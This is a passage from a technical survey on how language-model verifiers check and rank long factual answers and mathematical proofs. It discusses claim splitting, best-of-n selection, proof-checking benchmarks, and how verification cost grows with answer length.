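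Even $C$ depends on the splitter. In *VeriFact* (2025), FActScore's splitter produced 24.2 claims per answer, VERIFY's produced 18.5, and VeriFact's own produced 32.3. Repeated claims also distort the score. *MedScore* (2025) points out that a splitter that lists the same fact in several versions counts it several times. All candidates should therefore go through the same splitter, and scores from different systems are hard to compare.

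Longer answers tend to be less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at about 500. For descriptions of topics such as viruses and scientific concepts, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

Three explanations were tested for why a model's accuracy falls as its text gets longer. The first was that early mistakes cause later ones, but after an error was inserted into the first sentence of a biography, the rest was 91.2 percent accurate, compared with 90.8 percent after a correct opening. The second was that a long preceding text lowers accuracy, but a 200-word section on a person's career was about 92 percent accurate whether 100 or 400 words came before it. The evidence fitted the third explanation, that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. Texts with 400 words on one topic,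 either early life or career, were 86.0 percent accurate, compared with 88.3 percent for texts with 200 words on each.

The drop is small enough that ranking by precision alone would discard a lot of correct information. If claims are spread evenly over the text, and the first 100 words are equally accurate in short and long biographies, about 89 percent of the claims in the other 400 words are still correct.

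### Experiments that choose among long answers

Majority vote can't compare whole biographies, but it can work on their claims. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning*, sampled ten biographies for each of 183 people and had the generator split each one into claims. They then gave the same model one claim and one of the other biographies, told it to treat that biography as true, and asked whether the claim was true, false or inconclusive. A claim $c$ from biography $i$ gets the score

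$$g(c) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq i} [\text{biography } k \text{ supports } c],$$

where $N$ is the number of biographies and the bracket is 1 if the model answers "true" and 0 otherwise. The system returns the biography whose claims have the highest average score.

This raised the share of correct claims from 53.2 to 58.2 percent with Llama 2 7B, and from 63.1 to 66.5 percent with the 70B version. The selected biographies had slightly fewer claims than average. Asking the model to read all ten biographies and choose the most consistent one gave 53.5 percent with the 7B version and 61.6 percent with the 70B, so comparing claims worked better. A small automatic judge with access to Wikipedia scored the claims. Min and colleagues found that such a judge overrated two of their three generators by 14 to 17 points, so the differences between methods are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

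The gains were smaller on longer answers. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested the same selection method on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using LongFact, a set of prompts whose answers often exceed a thousand tokens. For all six models, precision rose by only 0.1 to 2.5 points and recall fell. F1@128 improved for two models and got worse for four.

The gain from choosing among sampled answers depends partly on how many claims each answer contains. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are right, and it varies little between samples when there are many claims. Suppose an answer has 17 claims, each independently right 53 percent of the time. Precision then has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and a perfect verifier choosing the best of ten answers would raise it by about 19 points. With 80 claims that are each right 90 percent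 of the time, the gain would be only about 5 points. Real samples also repeat each other's facts, which probably reduces the gain further.

Writing a new answer from the good parts of several avoids this limit. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the best-supported claims from all ten samples and asked it to write a biography from them, accuracy reached 67.7 percent for the 7B model and 73.1 percent for the 70B one. But on LongFact, Cheng and colleagues found that this method cut recall by 13 to 23 points. Their own method, integrative decoding, runs the model on many prompts in parallel, each containing the question and a different earlier sample. At every step it adds up the log-probabilities from all the prompts and picks the token with the highest total. This raised F1@128 for all six models, by 1.6 to 8.5 points. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) instead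 samples several versions of each sentence and keeps the one that shares the most words with the others. This improved the factuality of summaries, the only task it was tested on.

All these methods rely on agreement among samples, so they give a high score to a mistake that most samples share, like the $200 bicycle. None of these experiments ranked whole answers by retrieved evidence, and their models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are a poor basis for predicting how much evidence-based selection could improve current models' answers.

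Some newer methods remove or soften doubtful claims instead of choosing among answers. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to mark each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to keep unreliable material out of the answer. This raised Qwen3-8B's average VeriScore over five benchmarks from 65.6 to 70.6. Training the model to decline when it was likely to be wrong lowered the score to 30.2, because a refusal contains no supported claims. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) replaced doubtful claims with vaguer ones, such as a birth year instead of an exact date. Across five models, this balanced accuracy and retained information better than deleting the claims did.

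### Checking from memory and checking against evidence

A verifier can judge "Elsa Varga was born in 1911" from memory, but only if it learned the fact in training. It can instead check the claim against a passage about her, which requires the search to find the right passage and the verifier to read it correctly.

Min and colleagues showed how inaccurate a model can be when it judges claims without evidence. They gave ChatGPT claims from biographies written by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, and asked "True or False?" ChatGPT judged 82.1 percent of the claims true, but human annotators found support for only 42.5 percent. Even if ChatGPT accepted every supported claim, it must also have accepted more than two thirds of the unsupported ones, so its likelihood ratio was at most about 1.5. When the prompt included Wikipedia passages, the share it judged true fell to 47.6 percent.

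A model can often recognise a fact that it can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this the factual generation-verification gap. To control what the models had seen, they invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. They then tested whether each model could state a fact, accept it when offered, and reject a false version. The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. When further training on unrelated facts made the models forget, they kept the ability to verify the facts for longer than the ability to state them.

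When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on a changed answer to the same question, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers. The new training text contained no statement that the old answer had become false, and ordinary news often omits this too. A verifier working from memory might therefore accept that someone still leads a company they left last year.

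Commercial models show similar patterns. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right about half the time. When offered a score, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the false ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 6.7, so if a score has a 50 percent chance of being right, the model's acceptance raises that to 87 percent. But the researchers made up the false scores and didn't test best-of-n. A model may find it harder to reject its own wrong answers, since those are the ones it tends to generate.

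A verifier can rely less on its own memory when it has evidence to check against. In 2023, Guan and colleagues had four models write short paragraphs about topics from Wikipedia. The worst was FLAN-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google. People judged 10 percent of its sentences factual, compared with 37 percent for GPT-3.5, and none of its 25 paragraphs was factual throughout. Yet it was the best verifier overall when it had retrieved passages to read. On FEVER, a set of true and false statements based on Wikipedia, it led narrowly with 93.8 percent accuracy, against 92.8 percent for ChatGPT and 91.7 percent for GPT-3.5. ChatGPT was more accurate on one of the other datasets. FLAN-T5's advantage was clearer on sentences from the generated paragraphs, where its correlation with human judgements was 0.67, against 0.53 for ChatGPT.

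Without evidence, the order on FEVER reversed, with ChatGPT scoring 82.0 percent and FLAN-T5 74.4 percent. ChatGPT was also slightly better when given only the one passage that settled the question. FLAN-T5 did better when irrelevant passages were mixed in, as they usually are in search results. Because FLAN-T5 relied on the evidence, it did worse than ChatGPT when the evidence was false. Given a single passage written to contradict the truth, FLAN-T5 was right 9 percent of the time and ChatGPT 24 percent.

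These models are long out of date, but the distinction still holds. A newer checker by Goren and colleagues uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, which can search Wikipedia any number of times. On 500 hand-labelled claims, it accepted about 90 percent of the correct ones, and 92 percent of the claims it accepted were correct.

### What claim-by-claim checking misses

An answer can have perfect precision and still leave out the main point. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. Each statement in it is accurate, including that she was excluded from the line of succession and declared illegitimate, but it never explains how she became queen. Recall against $K$ wouldn't reliably catch this, because it counts facts regardless of which facts they are. FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong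 profession.

Splitting can also destroy the meaning of a statement. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of "James was born in 1998" split into "James was born" and "1998 exists". Both pieces would pass the check with almost any year in place of 1998. In medicine, the lost part may be a condition, as when "this drug is safe for adults without kidney disease" becomes "this drug is safe for adults", which is possibly dangerous. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) notes that a splitter can also add claims that aren't in the text or omit the text's mistakes, so the generator's score reflects the splitter's errors.

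Some statements connect facts. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence that says a championship win "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the win and the reputation without showing that one strengthened the other. Leaving the sentence whole preserves its meaning, but a search engine is less likely to find a page that supports all of it. Guan and colleagues got better results by checking whole sentences than by splitting them into atomic claims, probably because their splitter introduced errors.

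True statements can also mislead when they appear together. Suppose the biography says that Varga left her institute in March 1951 and that the institute discovered in April that money was missing. Both may be true, but most readers will conclude that she took it. The verifier can't reject that accusation because it is not in the list of claims. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a real limit, because readers can infer more from a logically sound claim than it supports. The survey also found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. The problem is smaller for arithmetic claims. VeriFin, one system in the survey, compares financial claims with company filings and passes the calculation to a logic solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92.

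## How is a long argument or proof checked and ranked?

One wrong step may invalidate a whole proof, while a biography with one wrong date is still mostly right. Scoring a proof by its share of correct steps, the way factual precision scores a text by its share of correct claims, would give high scores to failed proofs. A verifier can instead check whether the final answer is right, check whether the argument is valid, or find the first error.

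### A right answer, a valid argument and the first error

Suppose a fifth candidate for the bicycle question argues that a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent cut always lowers a price by $2, and concludes that the bicycle costs $198. The final answer is right, but the argument is invalid, because the price of a $1,000 bicycle would fall by $10. A verifier that checks only the final answer passes this candidate, but one that checks the argument should reject it, and one that looks for the first error should stop at the word "always".

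Language models often make this kind of mistake. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists common forms: assuming what was to be proved, testing a few small cases instead of proving the general claim, adding assumptions to the problem, and citing theorems that don't exist.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that covers both arguments and error locations. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, lacks justification or builds on an earlier mistake, and a solution counts as correct only if every step is correct. Claude Sonnet 4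 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct items and on wrong ones. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50 percent. In the last column, a verdict on a wrong solution counts as correct only if the verifier identifies the exact step of the first error.

| Verifier | Single steps | Whole solutions | First error |
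|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1% | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 57.0% | 49.4% |

All five did best at judging whole solutions and worst at finding the first error. A verifier can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason and still get credit for the verdict. A correct verdict is enough for choosing among candidates, but it doesn't help anyone repair the proof.

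Weak verifiers fail mostly by accepting wrong steps. The scores of Llama 3.3 70B imply that it accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps and 90 percent of the wrong ones, so it was only 1.1 times as likely to accept a correct step as a wrong one (its likelihood ratio).

Labels for validity are less reliable than labels for final answers. In one large collection of graded proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues put the human graders' accuracy at about 90 percent. A verifier can also score well on such data without following any mathematics. The same researchers tested a rule that rejects every proof about triangles and accepts others only if they contain three hyphens in a row. It was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often write bad geometry proofs, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate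 sections with hyphens.

### Whole proofs, single steps and pairs

The simplest method gives a model the whole proof and asks for a verdict. The wording of the request matters a lot. Mahdavi and colleagues tried several prompts with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, on 204 competition proofs, taking the majority of five verdicts. When they replaced a general-purpose prompt with one from an olympiad-solving system, the share of correct proofs that the model accepted fell from 99.9 to 87.1 percent, but the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 18 to 58 percent. Since the proofs were the same, the likelihood ratio (the acceptance rate for correct proofs divided by the rate for incorrect ones) must have risen about sixfold.

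Mahdavi and colleagues also trained the model on human verdicts, which raised its precision with a third prompt from 23 to 54 percent. As a control, they used problems with short final answers, where half of the solutions had the right answer. Training raised precision on these only from 60 to 63 percent, which is within the noise. A valid argument always reaches the right answer, so a verifier that checked validity would have had a precision close to 100 percent. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to spot the style of a poorly justified proof.

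Step-level verification should make it harder for a proof to pass on style alone. In the version tested, the model splits the proof into steps and judges each one, and the system accepts the proof only if every step passes. This used more tokens and rejected so many correct proofs that overall accuracy fell, although precision rose. Even if a verifier wrongly rejects only 2 percent of sound steps, independently of each other, a correct proof with 30 steps passes only 55 percent of the time.

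A model can instead rank proofs by comparing two at a time and picking the better one. A knockout tournament among 16 proofs takes 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120 but tends to pick a better proof. Comparisons need no threshold for acceptance, but a tournament produces a winner even when all the proofs are wrong.

Neither all-pairs tournaments nor averaging separate verdicts is clearly better for choosing a proof. Mahdavi and colleagues compared the two, averaging 32 verdicts per proof, with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B as verifiers. Which method did better depended on the model and the dataset. One of the two datasets had only 29 problems, so a single problem moved the result by 3.4 percentage points, and only 14 of those problems had any correct proof among the candidates. Adding a reference proof to the prompt didn't help either method.

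With hundreds of candidates, the system combines the two methods. A knockout tournament reduces 256 proofs to 16, and the system then returns the one with the best average over 32 verdicts. This takes about 750 calls, compared with more than 8,000 for judging every proof 32 times. On a 2025 US olympiad problem that gpt-oss-120b could only just solve, the combination picked a correct proof half the time, while the baseline never did. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one problem.

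The results on two harder problems from the same olympiad were less encouraging. GPT-5 judged 48 proofs by the weaker gpt-oss-120b, all of them wrong, and accepted 7 (15 percent). Giving GPT-5 a reference solution did not fix this, and neither did taking the majority of five verdicts. If one candidate in 50 were correct and the verifier accepted every correct one, a false acceptance rate of 15 percent would mean that only 12 percent of the accepted proofs were correct.

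### Are errors harder to find in longer arguments?

Formal logic allows a cleaner test of the effect of length than ordinary prose, because a program can determine which proofs are wrong. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, wrote proofs in a small language for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". They asked models whether each proof was correct and, if not, where the first error was. The table counts only the yes-or-no verdicts.

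| Proofs | Median length | Best model's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 short proofs | 29 lines | 97% | 50% |
| 300 longer, mostly flat proofs | 72 lines | 98% | 82% |
| 50 very long, deeply nested proofs | 823 lines | 69% | 82% |

In the first two sets, length made little difference to the strongest models. The main exception was a family of unusually long proofs in the second set, but those proofs also contained very large formulas. Most proofs in the second set are correct, so high overall accuracy can hide missed errors. GPT-5.2 scored 84 percent on the full task, which includes locating the error, but only 64 percent on the incorrect proofs.

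The third set, of 50 proofs, was much harder. Its proofs contain an average of 215 sub-proofs, each starting from a temporary assumption and nested about five deep. To check a line, a model must know which assumptions are in force there. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested four leading models, and all scored below the 82 percent they would have got by accepting every proof. GPT-5.4 was right on 48 percent, or about 24 proofs. Only nine proofs contained an error, so at least 17 of its roughly 26 mistakes were rejections of correct proofs.

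Length and nesting increased together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. But the good results on long, flat proofs suggest that length alone isn't the main difficulty, at least up to about 150 lines.

Hard2Verify doesn't settle the question for proofs in ordinary language, because it doesn't vary length while holding difficulty fixed. It does show that how a verifier uses extra computation matters. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned for longer, its step-level score (the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct and wrong steps) rose from 61 to 75. Taking a majority of up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20b barely helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking steps is sequential, so several quick readings can't replace longer reasoning.

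### Rewriting a proof as modules

If the trouble is keeping track of distant assumptions, putting everything a step needs next to it should help. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as a set of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The modules are in ordinary mathematical prose, so the method also works in areas that formal proof checkers don't yet cover.

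Two structures connect the modules. A dependency graph records which modules use the conclusions of others. It must contain no loops, since a loop would be a circular argument. A scope tree records which modules inherit assumptions, such as "let S be a vector space" at the start of a section, from a larger module.

After translating the proof, the model can compare the translation with the original and repair any differences. It then checks each module separately. For each check, the model is given the module's argument, all its premises and the statements of any other modules it uses, which the model assumes are proved. Another model call, the calibrator, decides which of the resulting objections are serious enough to count. The system runs the whole process several times and accepts the proof only if every run accepts it.

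Barkallah and colleagues prove that a network of fixed size can check a proof with $n$ modules in a number of calls proportional to $n$, and that the context per call, meaning the amount of text the model must read and write, doesn't depend on $n$. The theorem applies to translations in which every module is short and uses few others, and the scope tree is shallow. Each call then involves one short module, a few inherited premises and a few statements from other modules, and none of these grows with the proof. A single call on the whole proof has to read all of it, so its context grows in proportion to $n$.

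The theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that any real model will judge the modules correctly or can produce a good translation. But on Hard2Verify, the average context per module did stay roughly constant as proofs got longer.

Their example is a failed solution to problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. An early result shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The two statements are far apart in the original proof. In the rewritten proof, the early result appears beside the lemma that misuses it, and the verifier catches the mistake.

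Barkallah and colleagues define recall as the share of known errors that the verifier flags, and precision as the share of flags that match a known error. This precision is different from the precision of acceptance. On Hard2Verify, they used GPT-5.4 mini for every stage and compared the modules with a judge that reads the whole proof in one call. After eight runs, both methods had flagged around 90 percent of the wrong steps, but the modules produced 28 percent fewer false flags per proof.

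They then collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 specific mistakes. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40 percent of these errors, although the modules did better. The papers are both longer and more mathematically advanced than competition solutions, so the drop from 90 percent can't be attributed to length alone. The number of false flags is uncertain, because some flags counted as false may point to real errors that the authors never mentioned.

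The most detailed test used AI-written solutions from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research. It covered 16 proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. A flag counted as correct only if its explanation matched a referee's. With GPT-5.5, one run of the modules had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the single-call judge. Further runs raised the modules' recall to 0.71 but barely changed the judge's. The initial difference in recall amounts to about three errors. Only three of the proofs were correct, so the test is weak evidence of how often the method would reject valid work.

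Part of the benefit comes from the rewriting itself. On Hard2Verify, judging the translated proof in a single call still worked better than judging the original. But a translator can accidentally repair a gap in the proof or introduce a new one, just as a claim splitter can change a sentence's meaning.

### Rejecting a proof on any flagged error

Requiring every run to accept a proof sounds extreme, but it makes sense when a verifier misses most errors on any one reading. Suppose it accepts 95 percent of correct proofs and 60 percent of wrong ones, and its runs are independent:

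| Rule | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Majority of three | 99% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Reject on any flag in three | 86% | 22% | 4.0 |
| Reject on any flag in eight | 66% | 2% | 40 |

A majority vote accepts more wrong proofs than a single run does, because most runs miss the error and outvote the one that finds it. Rejecting a proof when any run flags an error catches far more errors, but each extra run is another chance to reject a correct proof. The actual gains are smaller because real runs aren't independent, and a model may overlook the same error every time.

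Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found the same pattern in practice, with majority voting making almost no difference. Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Compared with a single check, it lowered GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate on 1,000 human-graded olympiad solutions from about 34 to 18 percent. The correct acceptance rate also fell, from 92 to 85 percent, so the likelihood ratio (the correct acceptance rate divided by the false acceptance rate) rose from 2.7 to 4.6.

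Verifiers are sometimes right to reject a proof that is labeled correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected although the dataset listed them as correct. Nine contained critical errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor flaws, and two had been rejected on baseless objections. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. False alarms are therefore a worse problem for weak verifiers, and benchmark labels exaggerate the problem for strong ones.

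False acceptances matter most when correct proofs are rare and rejecting one would be a serious loss. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore require the verifier to accept at least a set share of correct proofs, such as 95 percent, and try to minimize the share of incorrect proofs it accepts. Human experts review every accepted proof, so the average number of reviews per valid proof found is one divided by the verifier's precision, the share of accepted proofs that are valid.

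Their method separates finding possible errors from confirming them. One model looks for errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it, always with the full text available. A validator then judges each proposed error 16 times, each time classifying it as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts on any one error reaches a threshold, so a single false alarm is no longer enough to reject a correct proof.

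Nie and colleagues compared this with 16 verdicts on the whole solution, using the best voting threshold that kept at least 95 percent of valid solutions. With gpt-oss-120b, the false acceptance rate fell from 62 to 30 percent on problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition, from 31 to 15 percent on Hard2Verify, and from 64 to 42 percent on First Proof. If one in 50 candidate solutions to Putnam problems were valid, experts would have to read about 16 accepted solutions for each valid one instead of 33.

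Rejecting a solution if any of its 16 whole-solution verdicts was negative usually failed the requirement. On the Putnam and First Proof sets, this rule rejected more than 10 percent of the valid solutions, whether the verifier was gpt-oss-120b or GPT-5-mini. But on Hard2Verify with GPT-5-mini, it rejected 83 percent of the wrong solutions and no valid ones, so the rule can work well when a verifier rarely rejects valid proofs.

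The threshold in these comparisons was chosen on the test data, which a real user couldn't do. In a separate Putnam test, Nie and colleagues set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions. Their method then rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Whole-solution voting could meet the same target only by accepting every solution.

The validator can also check errors proposed by other methods. On Hard2Verify, Nie and colleagues added it to the module checks of Barkallah and colleagues and could reject 92.6 percent of the wrong solutions without rejecting any valid ones. Voting on the module checks' verdicts could not reject any wrong solutions without also rejecting some valid ones. With stronger commercial models, Nie and colleagues' own method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main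 conclusions held after revision.

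## Why does the cost of checking grow with length?

Checking a candidate piece by piece can catch errors that a single reading misses, but it takes many more model calls. As answers get longer, there are more pieces to check, each check may have to reread more text, each verdict has to be more reliable, and fewer candidates are correct throughout. These effects grow at very different rates, and some also increase the compute needed to write candidates.

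### More pieces to check

Rajendhran and colleagues counted the calls that VeriScore, the claim-by-claim fact checker described earlier, makes to check an average answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims. It makes one model call per sentence, then one web search and one model call per claim, for a total of 14 + 23 + 23 = 60 calls. These take about 100 seconds, and the searches cost less than two cents.

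Best-of-16 therefore needs 960 calls. If the answers are ten times longer and make claims at the same rate, it needs 9,600 calls, which would take almost four and a half hours if run one after another. Running them in parallel takes less time but costs the same.

The cost of checking grows linearly with length, and the cost of writing grows roughly linearly too, so the ratio between them stays about the same for longer answers. The estimate of checking cost is too high when candidates overlap, because a system could look up each distinct claim only once. Sixteen biographies of one person, for example, share many facts.

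### Rereading the whole answer

In the pipeline that Rajendhran and colleagues describe, every extraction call includes the full answer so that the model can resolve words such as "she" and "there". At 25 tokens per sentence, a 14-sentence answer has 350 tokens, so the 14 calls, one per sentence, read 4,900 answer tokens in total. An answer ten times as long needs 140 calls that read 3,500 answer tokens each, or 490,000 in total, a hundred times as many. In general, if an answer has $m$ pieces of $\ell$ tokens and checking each piece requires reading the whole answer, the verifier reads $\ell m^2$ answer tokens.

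Caching makes this cheaper. When several calls begin with the same text, the provider can store the model's intermediate results for that text and charge less for reusing them. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), which works out the cost of checking software agents, uses a cached price of one fifth of the normal one in an example. At that price, the 14 calls cost as much as 1,260 uncached tokens instead of 4,900, and the 140 calls as much as 100,800 instead of 490,000. The cost still grows almost with the square of the length.

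Giving each check only the text it needs removes the quadratic growth. With 100 tokens of context per check, checking the short answer takes 1,400 tokens and checking the long one takes 14,000. The modular proof checks of Barkallah and colleagues work this way. The reduction depends on knowing which text each check needs, and a verifier that sees only nearby text will miss a contradiction between the first page and the last.

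### More reliable verdicts

If a verifier wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct steps and its errors are independent, a correct 100-step argument passes only $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent, of the time. Longer arguments therefore need more reliable checks, and the obvious way to get them is to repeat each check and take the majority result.

Let each vote be wrong with probability $e$, which must be below one half. The majority of $r$ independent votes is then wrong with probability at most $(4e(1-e))^{r/2}$. For all $m$ steps of a correct argument to pass with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that each majority is wrong with probability at most $\delta/m$. Solving for $r$ gives

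$$r \geq \frac{2\ln(m/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(4e(1-e))\big)}.$$

The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the length, which is very slow. If $e$ is 1 percent, three votes per step cut the error per step to 0.03 percent, and a correct 100-step argument passes 97 percent of the time. For 10,000 steps, seven votes per step are more than enough.

A verifier can avoid even this growth by deciding as it goes which steps to recheck. Asking whether any step is wrong is a case of what computer scientists call computing the OR of noisy bits. According to *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the number of checks must grow like $m \log m$ if the schedule is fixed in advance, but only like $m$ if each check can depend on earlier results. A simple version checks every step once and takes two more votes only on the steps it flags. On the 100-step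 argument, this takes about 102 checks instead of 300, and the argument passes 98 percent of the time. However, the verifier never rechecks a wrong step that passes its first check.

Repeated voting has worked on a very long task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. For each move, their system sampled answers until one had $k$ more votes than any other. These were votes on what to do next rather than verdicts on a finished step, but the arithmetic is similar. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

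$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At $p = 0.99$, a lead of two votes gives a 99 percent chance of getting 100 moves right, and a lead of four gives the same chance for a million. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because its steps are tiny and known in advance, a program can tell whether two answers match, and the right move is normally the most common answer. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded badly formatted responses, because formatting errors tended to come with bad reasoning and could make several votes fail together.

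Votes on a proof step are much less independent. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* and an earlier paper estimate how many independent votes a panel is equivalent to.

 As *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) gives it, the formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation between their errors. The earlier paper, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. However many such judges join, the total never passes $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

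Repeated votes from a single model probably overlap at least as much, since the same network processes the same text each time. If it wrongly rejects an average of one in 1,000 sound steps, and rejects those same steps on every vote, a correct 1,000-step argument passes at most 37 percent of the time, no matter how many votes are taken.

### Fewer fully correct candidates

A generator that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, independently, writes a flawless 500-step argument with probability $0.99^{500}$, or 0.66 percent. On average, it needs fewer than three candidates to produce a flawless argument of 100 steps, about 150 for 500 steps, and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. This increase in the number of candidates is the only one of the four effects that grows exponentially.

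Real errors are less evenly spread. If most steps are routine and a few are very hard, length matters less than the number of hard steps. A generator may also notice and correct a mistake, and factual text rarely has to be flawless.

A verifier can save work by stopping at the first error. In the 500-step example, a perfect verifier would check about 99 steps per candidate on average instead of 500, though the generator would still have written all 500.

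The next table combines the four effects for steps of 25 tokens, assuming that votes are independent and that each vote wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound steps. The number of votes is the smallest odd number that lets at least 95 percent of correct arguments pass. The last two columns show how many tokens the verifier reads for each token the generator writes.

| Steps | Votes per step | Average candidates needed | Read per token written, whole answer each time | Read per token written, 100 tokens of context |
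|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.1 | 30 | 12 |
| 100 | 3 | 2.7 | 300 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 152 | 2,500 | 20 |

The growing number of candidates doesn't affect these ratios, because the generator writes every candidate the verifier checks. Long arguments take a lot of compute mainly because correct ones are rare, and that would be true even if verification took no compute. Checking grows faster than writing because of rereading and, to a much smaller extent, repeated voting. The objection that verification takes too much compute for long answers is therefore strong against a verifier that rereads everything for each step, but much weaker against one that works with local context. The table leaves out the verifier's own written reasoning, which can take more compute than its reading.

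### Checking everything in one pass

Rajendhran and colleagues tried to avoid most of the calls by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, to extract and judge all the claims in an answer at once. Their system, VeriFastScore, searches the web once per sentence instead of once per claim. The model then reads the answer and about 4,000 tokens of search results, and writes a list of claims with verdicts. The average answer takes 14 searches and one model call, for a total of 15 calls instead of 60, so best-of-16 would take 240 calls instead of 960.

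They report that this is 6.6 times faster, but their average times, 104 seconds before and 23 after, give a speedup of only 4.5 times. The higher figure may be an average of the speedups on individual answers. Longer answers still take more time to check because the model has to read more evidence and list more claims.

VeriFastScore's scores had a 0.80 correlation with the full pipeline's. It missed 15 percent of the pipeline's claims and gave a different verdict on another 17.6 percent. Because the pipeline also makes mistakes, an author reviewed 401 of VeriFastScore's claims by hand. About 8.5 percent of the verdicts were wrong, and in three quarters of those cases VeriFastScore had accepted a claim that the evidence didn't support.

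The omissions are more worrying for long texts. The system left out claims in 6 of the 21 answers reviewed, and in half of those it extracted claims only from the last few sentences. The answers in this test set averaged 370 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how well a single pass would work on ten pages.

The correlation may also overstate how useful the system is for best-of-n. It covers answers to many questions from several models, some much more accurate than others. Best-of-n compares candidates for one question from one model, which differ less, so the same noise could change their order more often.

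A single pass also seems to need special training. GPT-4o, given the same task with three examples, missed 71 percent of the claims, and its scores correlated at only 0.33 with the pipeline's. Rajendhran and colleagues tried to train a model to output the score directly, without listing any claims, but abandoned it after it reached 75 percent accuracy on its training data and 45 percent on new data.

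### Checking before the answer is finished

In the 500-step example, the generator writes about 76,000 steps on average to get one flawless argument. If a perfect verifier checked each step as soon as it appeared, and the generator rewrote only the faulty ones, it would write about 505 steps on average.

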